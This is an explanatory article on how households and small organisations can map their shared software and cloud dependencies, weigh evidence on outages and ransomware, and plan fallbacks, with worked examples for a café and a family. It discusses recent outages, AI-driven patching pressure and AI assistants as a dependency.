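# How households and small organisations can limit harm from large-scale software failures

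## How one software failure reaches many homes and small organisations

A large-scale software failure is a fault in, or attack on, widely shared software or services that disrupts many unconnected users at once. One of the best known began on Friday 19 July 2024, when the American security company CrowdStrike released a faulty software update and Windows computers stopped working in airlines, hospitals and shops across the world. *CrowdStrike global outage has hit small businesses especially hard* (D'Innocenzio and Hadero, 2024) describes some of the smaller organisations affected. A one-man locksmith business in Melbourne lost its email, schedule and invoices. Some therapists at an online psychiatric practice in Maryland could not log on or make calls. A restaurant owner in New York could not open his accounts. The fault reached these otherwise unconnected people through the suppliers they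 shared.

Many vendors, the companies that supply software and online services, now run their programs on computers in large data centres instead of on the customer's own machine. Customers use the programs over the internet, an arrangement called cloud hosting. Vendors often rent those computers from a bigger company, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, so products from two rival firms can run on the same equipment. Small organisations without computer staff often pay a managed service provider, an outside firm that runs the computers of many such clients, usually remotely.

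An update, or patch, is a change to software that its maker sends out, often to close a security flaw. Many updates install themselves, which is convenient but means that one mistake can reach a great many machines within minutes. Criminals can also exploit many organisations' reliance on one supplier. An attacker who breaks into a managed service provider may be able to reach all its clients, for example with ransomware, an attack that encrypts data (scrambles it so that only the holder of a key can read it) or steals it, and demands payment.

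### Three suppliers, one cloud

In an invented example, a clinic with four staff buys its booking calendar from one vendor, its internet phones from another and its card reader from a third. All three vendors rely on the same cloud company, though the manager reasonably assumes they will not fail together. When the cloud company's systems fail one Monday at nine, the calendar will not load, so the receptionist does not know who is coming. Patients who ring get a busy tone, and those who turn up cannot pay by card.

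The cloud company is a shared dependency, meaning a single supplier or system that several seemingly separate services rely on. The clinic has no contract with it and may never have heard of it. Real practices have had milder disruptions than the clinic's. During the Microsoft outage of November 2026, for example, family doctors and pharmacies in Britain had to steer patients away from email (Lowden and Pye, 2026, *NHS among UK services impacted by global Microsoft outage*).

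On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault struck the northern Virginia data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest of the companies that rent out computing. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the trouble to a single blank entry in DNS, the directory that computers use to turn a name into a numerical address. AWS has programs that keep these addresses current for DynamoDB, a database on which many of its other services rely. Two copies of one such program were working at the same time. The first had fallen far behind and replaced the new list of addresses with an out-of-date one. The second, which was clearing away old lists, then deleted that old list. This left the database with no address, and engineers had to repair the entry by hand because the automatic system could not.

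They restored the entry in under three hours, but the disruption lasted more than fourteen. In the meantime, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them, and it then failed under the load of reconnecting. People calling businesses that used Amazon's call-centre service heard busy tones, error messages or silence. Some customers could not sign in to AWS, and for almost three hours they could not open a support request either.

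AWS had planned for a failure of its support site, and the site switched to another region as intended. But it still relied on a system that holds account details, and that system returned wrong answers, which led the site to turn away legitimate users. A fallback is another way of doing a task that does not rely on the failed system, so the spare support site did not qualify. The clinic would make the same mistake if it bought a second booking calendar from a vendor that rents from the same cloud.

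Some of the small businesses affected in July 2024 had fallbacks or improvised them. Staff at the Maryland psychiatric practice switched from Microsoft's phone lines to a rival's, and from Microsoft Teams to Zoom. An outside answering service was already taking patients' calls, and the practice's chief medical officer described its losses as minimal. The locksmith borrowed a friend's computer that did not run Microsoft software. The restaurant owner phoned his banks to ask for the account balances.

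The value of a fallback depends on the tolerable outage, which is how long a task can stop before the harm becomes serious. This can differ widely between tasks in one firm. That Friday, Tsvetta Kaleynska, who runs a consumer research company in Manhattan, could not pay her staff, send research to a client, or sign a contract that was due the same day. She had sorted out the payroll by Saturday, and the client gave her until Monday to send the research. But she could not sign the contract because the signing service Docusign was down, and the prospective client withdrew. She put the loss at nearly 25% of her yearly earnings. A paper signature could have saved the contract if the client had been willing to accept one. A firm can estimate such losses beforehand, task by task.

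### Four harms

Kaleynska's files stayed intact, and no one stole them. A widespread software failure can cause four kinds of harm. The first is an outage, when a service does not work for hours or days, though data is not necessarily lost or stolen. The second is permanent data loss, when a fault or an attacker destroys the only copy. The third is a lockout, when the owner cannot get into an account that otherwise works. The fourth is an intrusion, when someone encrypts or steals data. A measure that protects against one of these harms may do nothing against another, and may even make it more likely.

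| Measure | Service unavailable | Data lost for good | Owner locked out | Intruder encrypts or steals data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy of the data | Staff can read records, little more | Protects | Contents stay readable without the account | Protects against encryption, not theft |
| Second proof at sign-in | No effect | Stops some deletions by intruders | Can cause it | Protects |
| Phone line or card reader from an unrelated supplier | Protects | No effect | Keeps that one task going | No effect |
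| Installing updates quickly | Can cause it | Closes some routes to deletion | No effect | Protects |

Dutch ransomware cases show the split in the first row. GÉANT's *University of Twente maps decision making process for ransomware victims* summarises an analysis of 481 attacks, drawn from police files and from a firm that helps victims recover. Organisations with backups from which they could restore their data were 27.4 times less likely to pay the ransom. Victims whose data the attackers had also stolen paid no more often than others, but those who did pay gave 5.5 times as much. The University of Twente's *UT maps decision making processes of victims of ransomware* explains that the analysis treats whether to pay and how much to pay as separate decisions. A backup affects the first decision because it replaces the data the attacker has locked, but it doesn't remove the attacker's copy.

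The second row concerns multi-factor authentication, which means signing in with a second proof, such as a code or a hardware key, besides the password. It keeps intruders out but occasionally locks out the owner too. *DuoLungo* (Prapty and Tsudik, 2026) examined nine months of sign-in logs from 2,559 people, nearly all students, at the University of California, Irvine, where users confirm a sign-in by tapping a button in a phone app. It reports that 4.35% of sign-ins failed because the user did not complete that step. Of 57 people who answered a follow-up survey, 25 had experienced at least one failed sign-in. Most of these failures presumably took only a few seconds and another try to fix. Lasting lock-outs happen when the phone is lost or replaced, and respondents mentioned trouble after changing devices or numbers.

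### How far to trust the evidence

Small firms looking for advice are likely to encounter the claim that 60% of small businesses close within six months of a cyberattack. The National Cybersecurity Alliance is often cited as the source, but its *National Cyber Security Alliance Statement Regarding Incorrect Small Business Statistic* explains that the figure did not come from its research and that it cannot verify the origin. Managed service providers were still putting the number on their sales pages in 2026, according to MSP Success' *The phony 60% cyberattack statistic refuses to die* (2026). Adrian Sanabria looked for real cases and found only a few dozen businesses that had closed because of an attack, according to This Week in Security's *The top highlights from Black Hat, Def Con, and BSides Las Vegas* (2026). That count is surely too low, because small businesses can close without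 any news coverage, but it doesn't support anything like 60%.

Better evidence exists, in three grades. The strongest compares outcomes between those who had a protective measure and those who did not. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024) gathers 18 studies of this kind. Eleven come from industry, many of them from insurers, who can see which customers file claims. Even in these studies, a difference in outcomes may not be caused by the measure. One industry study found that 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, against 81% of those without it. Multi-factor authentication does not help restore encrypted files, so the more likely explanation is that firms that use it are better run in general and recover better. Researchers also study what they can measure from outside a firm, such as how its web servers are configured, much more often than what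 happens inside it. All 18 studies concern security measures and security incidents, so they do not help a shop judge whether a second card reader is worth having.

Surveys and case reports made after an incident, such as the stories of the locksmith and the psychiatric practice, rank below that. They show that a fallback can work, but not how often it does or how many firms tried the same thing and failed. Most research on small firms is of this grade. *Unaware, Unfunded and Uneducated* (2023), a review of the field, counted 102 studies that relied on interviews and surveys, mainly to find out what small firms lacked. It found none that examined the measures firms already had and whether those measures worked. The review also notes that many of these studies reason in a circle, because they rely on what owners said about security to conclude that owners know little about it.

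The lowest grade is official or expert advice without outcome data. N.C. Cooperative Extension's *Digital Disruption*, a guide for households in North Carolina, recommends keeping a paper list of contacts and emergency cash in small bills, and learning to use a phone as an internet hotspot. It cites no study of whether these steps helped families during an outage. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) rates security research as strong, moderate or limited on a scale modelled on the medical GRADE system, which rates the quality of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. Keeping some cash at home can therefore be good advice despite the thin evidence, because it costs almost nothing and plainly works when card machines fail.

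Comparisons and surveys are both weakened by selection, because researchers can count only the victims who come forward, and those victims differ from the rest. In *To report or not to report*, Matthijsse, van't Hoff-de Goede and Leukfeldt (2025) presented a hypothetical ransomware attack to 2,496 Dutch freelancers and owners of small and medium-sized firms who had never experienced one. About 92% said they would contact the police. Among 189 actual victims, about 18% did. Some didn't because they had solved the problem themselves or with outside help, and some because they thought the police would do nothing. Press coverage is even less complete, as *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (2026) cites an estimate that only about 3% of security incidents become public, with a skew by revenue, industry and type of incident.

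Some of the four harms are also easier to notice than others. An owner knows when the computers are down but may not notice a quiet theft. *The Good, The Bad and The Missing* (2021), a review of security in Australian small businesses, notes that few of them can afford the monitoring that would reveal one. Some owners who do find out stay silent out of embarrassment. Surveys therefore tend to count outages and encrypted files fairly well but miss much of the theft. SecureWorld's *Survey Reveals the Top Cybersecurity Risks, Challenges for SMBs* reports that 5.6% of small businesses did not know whether they had had a breach in the past year. Some of those that reported no breach must also be wrong.

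*Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate how many attacks are missing from the records. It uses three lists of Dutch victims from 2019 to 2022: police reports, the files of one incident-response firm (a company that victims hire to help them recover), and the sites where gangs publish the names of victims who have not paid. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals and relies on the overlap between lists. For example, if one list has 100 names, another has 50 and they share 25, the first list contains half of the names on the second. If the lists are independent, the first probably contains about half of all victims, so there are about 200 in total. With three lists, the researchers could relax the assumption of independence.

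An estimated 41% of attacks on large companies and 40% of those on medium-sized ones appear on at least one list. The figure for companies with up to 50 employees is 12%, but it is judged unreliable because only 12 of the 332 small victims appear on more than one list, which leaves very little overlap to work from. Alternative versions of the model put the number of small victims missing from the lists anywhere from 751 to almost 12,000. The lists also lean towards bigger firms, because small ones often cannot afford an incident-response company and gangs may prefer to publish well-known names.

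Police files can misstate how strongly backups are linked to ransom payments, even when every victim on file has told the truth, because victims who pay and victims who refuse may report at different rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 victims with backups pay, compared with 60 of 100 without, a sixfold difference. If half of those who refuse to pay go to the police, but only a fifth of those who pay do, the files will show 2 payers among 47 victims with backups and 12 among 32 without, a nearly ninefold difference. If the two reporting rates are swapped, the difference shrinks to less than fourfold. The 27.4-fold difference in the Dutch cases comes partly from police files. A gap that wide would probably remain under any plausible pattern of reporting, but its exact size might change.

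## Whether large software failures are becoming more common

According to the best public count, large outages of everyday services have become rarer since about 2022. That is hard to reconcile with mid-November 2026, when email, flights, payroll and online banking in the United States all broke down within six days. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) collects the explanations that companies and agencies had published by 18 November, and later statements have filled some of the gaps.

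| Date | What failed | Stated cause | Security fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Nov | Microsoft 365: email and other office services | A hidden Windows defect that heavy load exposed | Unknown |
| 13 Nov | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator: its air traffic network | Two types of router that could not work together, according to its contractor | No |
| 13 Nov | Workday: payroll and timekeeping software | Spare systems wrote to the live databases | No |
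| 16 Nov | United Airlines: apps that pilots need before take-off | None published | Unknown |
| 16 Nov | JPMorgan Chase: payments and transfers | A software bug in the bank's own hardware systems | Unknown |
| 17 Nov | National Security Agency (NSA), a US spy agency: its internal network | Systems did not restart properly after patching | Yes |
| 17 Nov | Apple: iCloud, Apple Pay and the App Store | A faulty internal update | Unknown |

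Five of the seven failures followed a change or a test. Apple and the NSA had installed updates, and Microsoft and the FAA's contractor had changed their networks. Workday appears to have caused its outage by testing its disaster recovery site, the spare systems that a company keeps for emergencies.

In its report of 20 November, Microsoft (2026) blames its email outage on a Windows defect that existed only in the configuration the email service used. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) traces the defect to a July update. The outage came on 12 November, when three ordinary conditions coincided: planned maintenance had reduced the number of working servers, traffic from the chat and video program Teams had moved onto the email system's servers, and North America was at its busiest. The servers stopped responding, and the system automatically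 sent their traffic elsewhere, which presumably overloaded other servers in turn. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that 450 million users lost their inboxes for nearly a day.

The companies involved still disagree about what caused the FAA's failure. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports that on 30 November L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, blamed the mismatched routers. L3Harris added that switching one telecom circuit from copper wire to fibre had made the problem worse. The network then received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and controllers' systems became unstable at 17 of the FAA's 22 main centres. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the maker of the routers where the flood of attempts began, replied that its device worked exactly as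 L3Harris had configured it, according to Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*. In its account dated 15 November, the FAA said the root cause was still under investigation.

Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights, though the FAA cautions that the halt did not directly cause all of them. A similar fault, which did not involve AI, delayed 820 flights in 2009 after a technician at Harris, now part of L3Harris, misconfigured a router.

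### Rushed patches or coincidence

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, offered the explanation for the outages that took hold in Washington. He argues that AI now finds flaws in so many systems, so quickly, that companies and agencies feel they must patch them all at once, which strains systems not built for that pace (Starks, 2026, *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also told a House committee that the rate of patching and upgrading was rising.

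Clayton nevertheless called the outages unrelated, while Representative James Walkinshaw told him at the same hearing that they were no coincidence. Both could be right, because a season of heavy patching could make many separate outages more likely without any one of them triggering the next. Officials agree that they have found no evidence of a cyberattack behind any of the outages.

The individual incidents support Warner less than the speeches do. Hochstein found only one, the NSA's, in which security patching was explicitly reported. In October, an alert about flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, set off a rush to patch. Clayton said that some of the NSA's systems did "not come back up" as expected afterwards. Matishak (2026) reported in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* that the network was unreliable for three days.

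Even there, AI's role is uncertain. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that AI helped to find the PHP flaws. But *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) notes that nobody had established whether AI or people found the flaw behind the NSA's maintenance. Microsoft has said that AI agents did not cause its outage, but it has not said what the summer change was for. If the change turns out to have been a security fix, Warner would have a second, much bigger example.

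Starks also mentions a newspaper report that industry and government officials blamed AI-driven patching in private briefings to Congress. The officials may know things the companies have not published, but they have some reason to favour this explanation, since rushing to fix other people's flaws sounds better than botching a test.

Downdetector, a website where people report that a service is not working, received 6.4 million reports from the United States in the seven days to 17 November, four times the usual number (Gioino, 2026, *‘The whole internet screams at once’*). Mark Giles, who directs research at Downdetector's parent company, Ookla, nevertheless called the timing "a bit of a coincidence" and saw nothing linking the outages.

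Giles's case rests on the longer record. Downdetector calls an outage large if one company draws more than 50,000 US reports in a day, and records slightly more than one a week. The November week had four. Outages in Downdetector's American and British data have declined since about 2022, leaving out the pandemic years. Giles also describes a cycle in banking that can occur without AI. A bank launches something new and spends less on resilience, outages gradually increase, customers complain, and the bank invests in resilience again.

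A rough calculation supports the view that November's cluster of large outages was a coincidence. If such outages occur independently, at an average of 1.1 a week, the standard Poisson formula gives about a 2.6% chance of four or more in any given week. That comes to one or two weeks a year like the one in November.

The same formula predicts a week with five or more only about once in three or four years. Downdetector recorded two such weeks in the past year, one at Christmas and one in June. Large outages therefore seem to bunch more than chance would predict, perhaps because services share suppliers or because the same busy days strain them all. Outages can bunch without becoming more frequent, but for a household the bunching may matter more than the frequency.

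### How AI could raise the rate

There are more software flaws to patch than before. Researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and also attributes the rise to language models, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

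Any update that fixes software can also break it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vendor sends out 100 updates a year and one in 1,000 causes an outage. Its customers can expect an outage about once in ten years. If the number of updates doubles, and haste doubles the share that cause outages, they can expect one every two and a half years. Deutscher argues that engineers are more likely to make mistakes when they have less time to prepare a patch. Former security officials gave a similar warning to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*.

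The number of updates need not grow as fast as the number of flaws. Microsoft releases most of its fixes together once a month, so 1,400 fixes create far fewer than 1,400 separate chances of an outage. But larger bundles give engineers more changes to test together and more possible causes to check when something breaks.

Attackers add to the pressure to install patches quickly. Anyone who compares the software before and after a public patch can work out where the flaw was, which puts everyone who hasn't installed the patch at risk. Skilled people have done this for years, and according to Grantham-Philips and colleagues, Google reported in November that criminals now use language models to do it. The faster attackers can analyse patches, the less time everyone else has to test them before installing them. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the same reporters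 that AI is better at exploiting bugs than at fixing them.

Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of the flaws available to them, according to VulnCheck, and that share has barely changed. But the total number of flaws has doubled, and so has the number exploited, from roughly 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 out of 100,000 in 2026. The 2026 figure could rise, since attackers may start exploiting flaws that researchers found this autumn.

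Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate how much AI helps attackers overall. They modelled nine kinds of attack and broke the yearly damage from each into four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from a success. They estimated how AI changes each factor, using AI systems' scores on two hacking tests as a guide. Estimated total damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and no single factor explained most of the rise. Because the factors multiply, a 20% increase in each would roughly double the yearly damage.

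These are expert guesses from nine cybersecurity specialists, who gave estimates for one scenario, and from language models playing the part of experts, which the researchers used to produce many more. The language models generally predicted less extra damage than the specialists did. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They also modelled the AI systems of 2025, and today's models are probably much closer than those systems were to reliably doing every task in both tests. The estimates are significantly higher for a system that can do that.

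AI may also make failures more common by straining existing computer systems. Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, expects businesses to struggle to upgrade ageing computers while AI keeps finding serious flaws in them. Raj Rajarajan, who directs a cybersecurity institute at City St George's, University of London, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that engineers did not design much of today's infrastructure for the computing load of large AI services. If so, heavy use of those services could itself cause outages.

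If hurried patching were already causing many large outages, October should have had a lot of them. Microsoft was shipping its record number of fixes, and the PHP alert led some operators to take systems offline for a time, according to Claims Journal's *Critical PHP Flaws Spur Global Patch Effort, Temporary Shutdowns* (2026). Yet October was quiet by Downdetector's count. This is only a rough test, because patches can cause failures after a delay. The NSA's network failed weeks after the alert, and Microsoft's defect had been present since July. Still, hurried patching seems more likely to cause outages in future than to have caused those that week in November.

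The forecast could also eventually stop being true. AI is mostly finding flaws that already existed, and once a vendor fixes a flaw, attackers can't use it against up-to-date machines. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, accepts that faster patching may cause more frequent outages but still calls the pace vital. For most people, more outages for a few years would be a reasonable trade for fewer successful attacks later, but not for a shop that can't take payments on the day a patch goes wrong.

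### What the counts leave out

Downdetector counts complaints, so it works best for services that millions of people use directly. A failure of the NSA's classified network would produce none. Neither would the November breach of an unclassified CIA system, which Grantham-Philips and colleagues also report, because it didn't disrupt anything the public uses. A booking system used by 300 clinics could be down all day and get far fewer than 50,000 reports. The falling number of large outages is therefore good news about the biggest vendors, but it is little evidence about the small ones that a clinic may depend on just as heavily. Downdetector's data also don't show what caused an outage, so they can't settle the argument about patching.

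The number of software flaws found depends partly on how hard people look for them. If a vendor ran a better search tool over unchanged software, its count would rise, but its customers would be no worse off. Incident counts, by contrast, can be too low. The Dutch ransomware records suggest that they can miss most small victims.

Surveys avoid some of this by asking firms directly. In the British government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025*, 43% of businesses said they had noticed a breach or attack in the previous twelve months, down from 50% a year earlier. The fall came mostly from very small and small firms noticing fewer phishing attempts, which are messages meant to trick people into giving away passwords or money. The share of businesses reporting ransomware rose from under 0.5% to about 1%, or an estimated 19,000 firms.

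Fewer reports of phishing could mean fewer messages or more convincing ones, and a survey can't show which. The ransomware figure comes from a small number of victims in a sample of about 2,200 businesses, so the size of the rise is uncertain. The interviews ended in December 2024, long before the flaw counts of 2026, so they cannot show whether the newest AI tools have changed anything for small firms. They do show that the number of attacks and the amount of harm can move in opposite directions.

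Large outages may likewise be getting rarer while the worst become more severe. The November figures give some indication of how much one outage can dominate the total. Microsoft's accounted for nearly 3.9 million of the week's 6.4 million US reports, and was the largest Downdetector had recorded since the AWS failure of October 2025. Without it, the week would have had about 2.5 million reports, against roughly 1.6 million in a typical week. The halt to flights was the longest since September 2001. A yearly count gives each of these events the same weight as an hour-long problem with a music service.

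A count of failures also doesn't show how many services fail at once. On 17 November, Downdetector flagged 67 US services, the most of any day that year, compared with 16 on a typical day. For a small organisation with a fallback, this can matter more than anything else in the data, because the fallback may fail at the same time.

Suppose a shop has two ways to take payment, and each fails on one day a year. If the failures are independent, both will fail on the same day about once in 365 years. If half of each method's failures come from a cloud company they share, both will fail together about once every two years. The shop would be unable to take payments far more often, even though a count of each method's outages would be the same as before.

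### Weaknesses in cryptography

Few dependencies are as widely shared as cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves that a website or an update is genuine. Most vendors rely on the same few cryptographic methods. On 5 December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they name no algorithms and withhold their methods. They told the US government before the public.

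The companies say that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand future quantum computers. Both have brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard that online finance uses. Bitcoin's price still fell sharply.

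Government agencies have taken the finding seriously without raising public alarm. On 2 December the NSA urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. The Record reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use, but it too saw no immediate threat.

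Nobody has reported an outage or a theft that used these weaknesses, so they don't yet add to any count of failures. They could still lead to some. Replacing an algorithm means changing software on a vast number of machines, and Warner was worried about doing that kind of work in a hurry. Theft is a slower danger, because an attacker who copies encrypted records today can keep them until someone publishes a way to read them, which is a greater concern for a clinic than for a café.

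A household can't replace these algorithms itself. The new ones will arrive in ordinary updates to phones, browsers and routers, and a device whose maker has stopped sending updates will probably never get them.

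## Listing what you depend on and what a failure would cost

The owner of a small firm can find most of its weak points in an afternoon with a sheet of paper. The procedure has six steps, and households can follow it too.

1. List the tasks that have to continue, such as taking money, ordering stock or renewing a prescription. Start from tasks instead of programs, because there is often more than one way to do a task.
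2. Write down the vendor behind each task. Include the broadband and phone companies.
3. Set the tolerable outage for each task, in hours or days.
4. Look for shared dependencies. Go through the vendors one at a time and mark every task that would stop if that vendor failed.
5. Note the fallback. Count it only if it would work while the vendor's systems are down, and if more than one person knows how to use it.
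6. Rank the gaps. Tasks with a short tolerable outage and no fallback come first, starting with those that lose the most per hour.

The ranking depends on how long an outage might last, and one day is a sensible length to plan for. The AWS failure lasted more than fourteen hours and Microsoft's email outage nearly a day. Ransomware can put a firm's own computers out of use for far longer.

### A café and a household

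Suppose a café is open 10 hours a day and takes 200 an hour (in any currency), 80% of it by card. It must pay rent and wages whether or not customers come, so each lost sale costs it the 60% of the price that remains after paying for ingredients. Closing for a day costs 1,200, and an hour without card payments costs up to 96.

| Café task | Vendor | Tolerable outage | Shared dependency | Fallback | Rank |
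|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take orders at the till | Till software company | 1 hour | Broadband | None | 1 |
| Take card payments | Card company | 1 hour | Broadband | Cash, if customers carry it | 2 |
| Order milk and bread | Wholesaler's website | Until 6 p.m. | Broadband, email account | Phone the wholesaler | 3 |
| Pay staff | Payroll program, bank | 2 days | Email account | Repeat last month's payments through the bank | 4 |
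| Write menus and reply to messages | AI assistant | 1 week | Unknown | The owner writes them | 5 |

The till ranks above the card reader because it has no fallback and its failure could stop cash sales too, costing 120 an hour. Broadband appears three times, so a broadband failure would harm the café more than any single row shows.

The second example is a household of four, one of whom takes medication every day.

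| Household task | Vendor | Tolerable outage | Shared dependency | Fallback | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renew the prescription | Doctor's app, pharmacy's system | Until the tablets run out | One parent's phone | Phone or visit, with a paper copy of the prescription | 1 |
| Reach each other and the emergency services | Mobile network | Minutes in an emergency | The same phone | A second phone on another network | 2 |
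| Buy food | Bank, supermarket | 3 days | The same phone | Cash, food in the cupboard | 3 |
| Heat the home | Thermostat app | One winter night | Broadband | Controls on the boiler | 4 |

The family's main shared dependency is a phone, which they use to order the tablets, make calls and pay for the shopping. How long an outage they can tolerate for the medication depends partly on when they reorder. If they reorder when three days of tablets remain and the pharmacy takes two days, they can cope with a one-day outage at most. If they reorder with ten days left, they can cope with an eight-day outage. Missing some medicines becomes dangerous within hours, and pharmacies limit how early they will refill some prescriptions, so the family should ask the pharmacist what to do if the system is down.

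### Dependencies that no invoice shows

You can find your direct vendors on bills and bank statements, but the companies those vendors rely on are harder to identify, as two failures in the autumn of 2025 showed.

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between many websites and their visitors, speeding up pages and blocking attacks. On 18 November 2025, large parts of that network stopped delivering traffic for about three hours. Cloudflare (2025) explained the same day that the failure began with a change to database permissions. The change made a routine query return duplicate rows, which doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to recognise automated visitors. Cloudflare sends out a new copy of that file every few minutes to keep up with attackers, so the oversized version quickly reached every machine. The software that read the file crashed because the file exceeded its size limit.

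The network kept recovering and failing again because only part of the database had received the change, so some copies of the file were still good. The engineers first suspected an attack. Their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, also went down, but that was a coincidence. ThousandEyes, a network monitoring service, lists the social network X and the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic among those affected. Few of their customers would have guessed that the three shared a supplier.

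Most website owners could not log in to Cloudflare's control panel to change their settings, because the login page used Cloudflare's own test for telling people from machines, and that test had failed too. Owners who had already logged in fared better. Small firms can learn from this to check, before an outage, whether they could leave a service while it is down.

AWS divides its data centres into regions to keep a failure in one from spreading to others, but in October 2025 the fault in northern Virginia did spread. AWS reported that some customers had trouble signing in to its control panel in other regions. A defect in Redshift, its data analysis service, made every region rely on northern Virginia to look up certain users, so customers around the world briefly could not use those accounts. heise online's *AWS Outage* adds that the failure crippled the messaging app Signal for hours.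 A shop that took bookings through a service on AWS and kept in touch with its staff by Signal could have lost both at once.

Two vendors on the same cloud won't necessarily fail together. During the AWS outage, servers that were already running stayed healthy, but attempts to start new ones failed for hours. A vendor with a steady number of servers could therefore do better than one that adds servers every morning to meet demand.

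An easy way to look for hidden dependencies is to check which services stopped on 20 October and 18 November 2025. Old emails and vendors' online incident records may show this. Services that stopped on the same day probably share a dependency. A service that kept working may still share it, because its vendor may have changed suppliers since then or the fault may have missed the part it uses. The owner can also ask each vendor which cloud company it relies on.

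Few businesses formally review the risks from their suppliers. In DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the annual survey by Britain's science and technology department, 12% of micro businesses (those with fewer than ten staff) said they do this for their immediate suppliers. Among businesses of all sizes, 15% do so, and 6% look at their suppliers' own suppliers. When asked about security in buying software, 38% of businesses said it was not a major concern because they buy from established companies. Buying from established companies is a fair reason to expect competent security, but it doesn't prevent one failure from affecting several suppliers at once, because those companies are the ones other vendors are most likely to depend on too.

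Firms without a planned fallback tend to improvise one during an outage. After the Cloudflare failure, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for organisations to ask themselves, including whether staff had moved work to personal devices or opened new accounts "just for now", and whether anyone planned to undo those changes. Customer records can remain in a forgotten account long after the outage, at risk of theft.

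### AI assistants as a dependency

In the British survey, 31% of businesses and 25% of charities were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Only about a quarter of those had any practice for managing the security risks. The percentages are a poor guide to how many small firms rely on AI now, because they include organisations that were only considering it and the interviews took place between August and December 2025. Staff use AI assistants for writing, research, coding and customer support, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026).

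AI services such as Claude and ChatGPT fail more often than most office software. Uptime Institute (2026), which studies the reliability of data centres, reports that Anthropic's Claude was available to programs that connect to it about 99.05% of the time over the 90 days to late April 2026, which means roughly 20 hours of disruption. *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* (Zahn, 2026) gives 90-day totals of 13 hours for Claude and 8 for OpenAI's ChatGPT by early September.

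If those 13 hours were spread evenly through the week, a firm that works 40 hours a week would notice about three of them in a quarter. It might notice more, because *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* found that failures at both companies followed a strong weekly pattern. The paper also found that ChatGPT failed less often than Claude but took longer to recover.

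Advanced Television also reports Ookla's count of days with serious disruption across four AI assistants, which rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Part of that rise comes from the method. Ookla counts a day as disrupted when a service receives more than ten times its median number of daily complaints over the whole period. Claude had almost no complaints in early 2025, which lowered its median, so it could pass the threshold easily once it had many more users. It accounts for 39 of the 51 days. ChatGPT accounts for only two, and it had fewer complaints on a typical day in April 2026 than a year earlier.

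Having a second AI assistant as a fallback didn't help everyone on the morning of 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok all failed. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that simultaneous failures like this were unusual. The times that Info-Tech Research Group collected imply that all three were failing for some users for at least 34 minutes.

Chance alone would rarely produce that much overlap. If ChatGPT is down for 8 hours in 90 days and Claude for 13, and the two fail independently, they should be down together for about three minutes in total. Still, one morning is weak evidence of a link. Outages that cluster in busy hours will overlap more than this estimate, and people who leave a failed assistant may overload the next one.

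The companies gave different causes for their outages. Anthropic blamed its infrastructure, OpenAI reported a routing error, and Grok's owner said its computing centre in Memphis had failed and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). No public information confirms a common cause. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the overlap was a coincidence or the result of a shared dependency that outsiders couldn't see.

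This matters little to the café, because the owner can write a menu without help, but it would matter a great deal if an AI service took the bookings or answered the phone. Some vendors also build AI from these companies into their own products, so the list should include any task that a vendor's AI assistant does. The best fallback is often a person who still knows how to do the job.

### When a measure pays for itself

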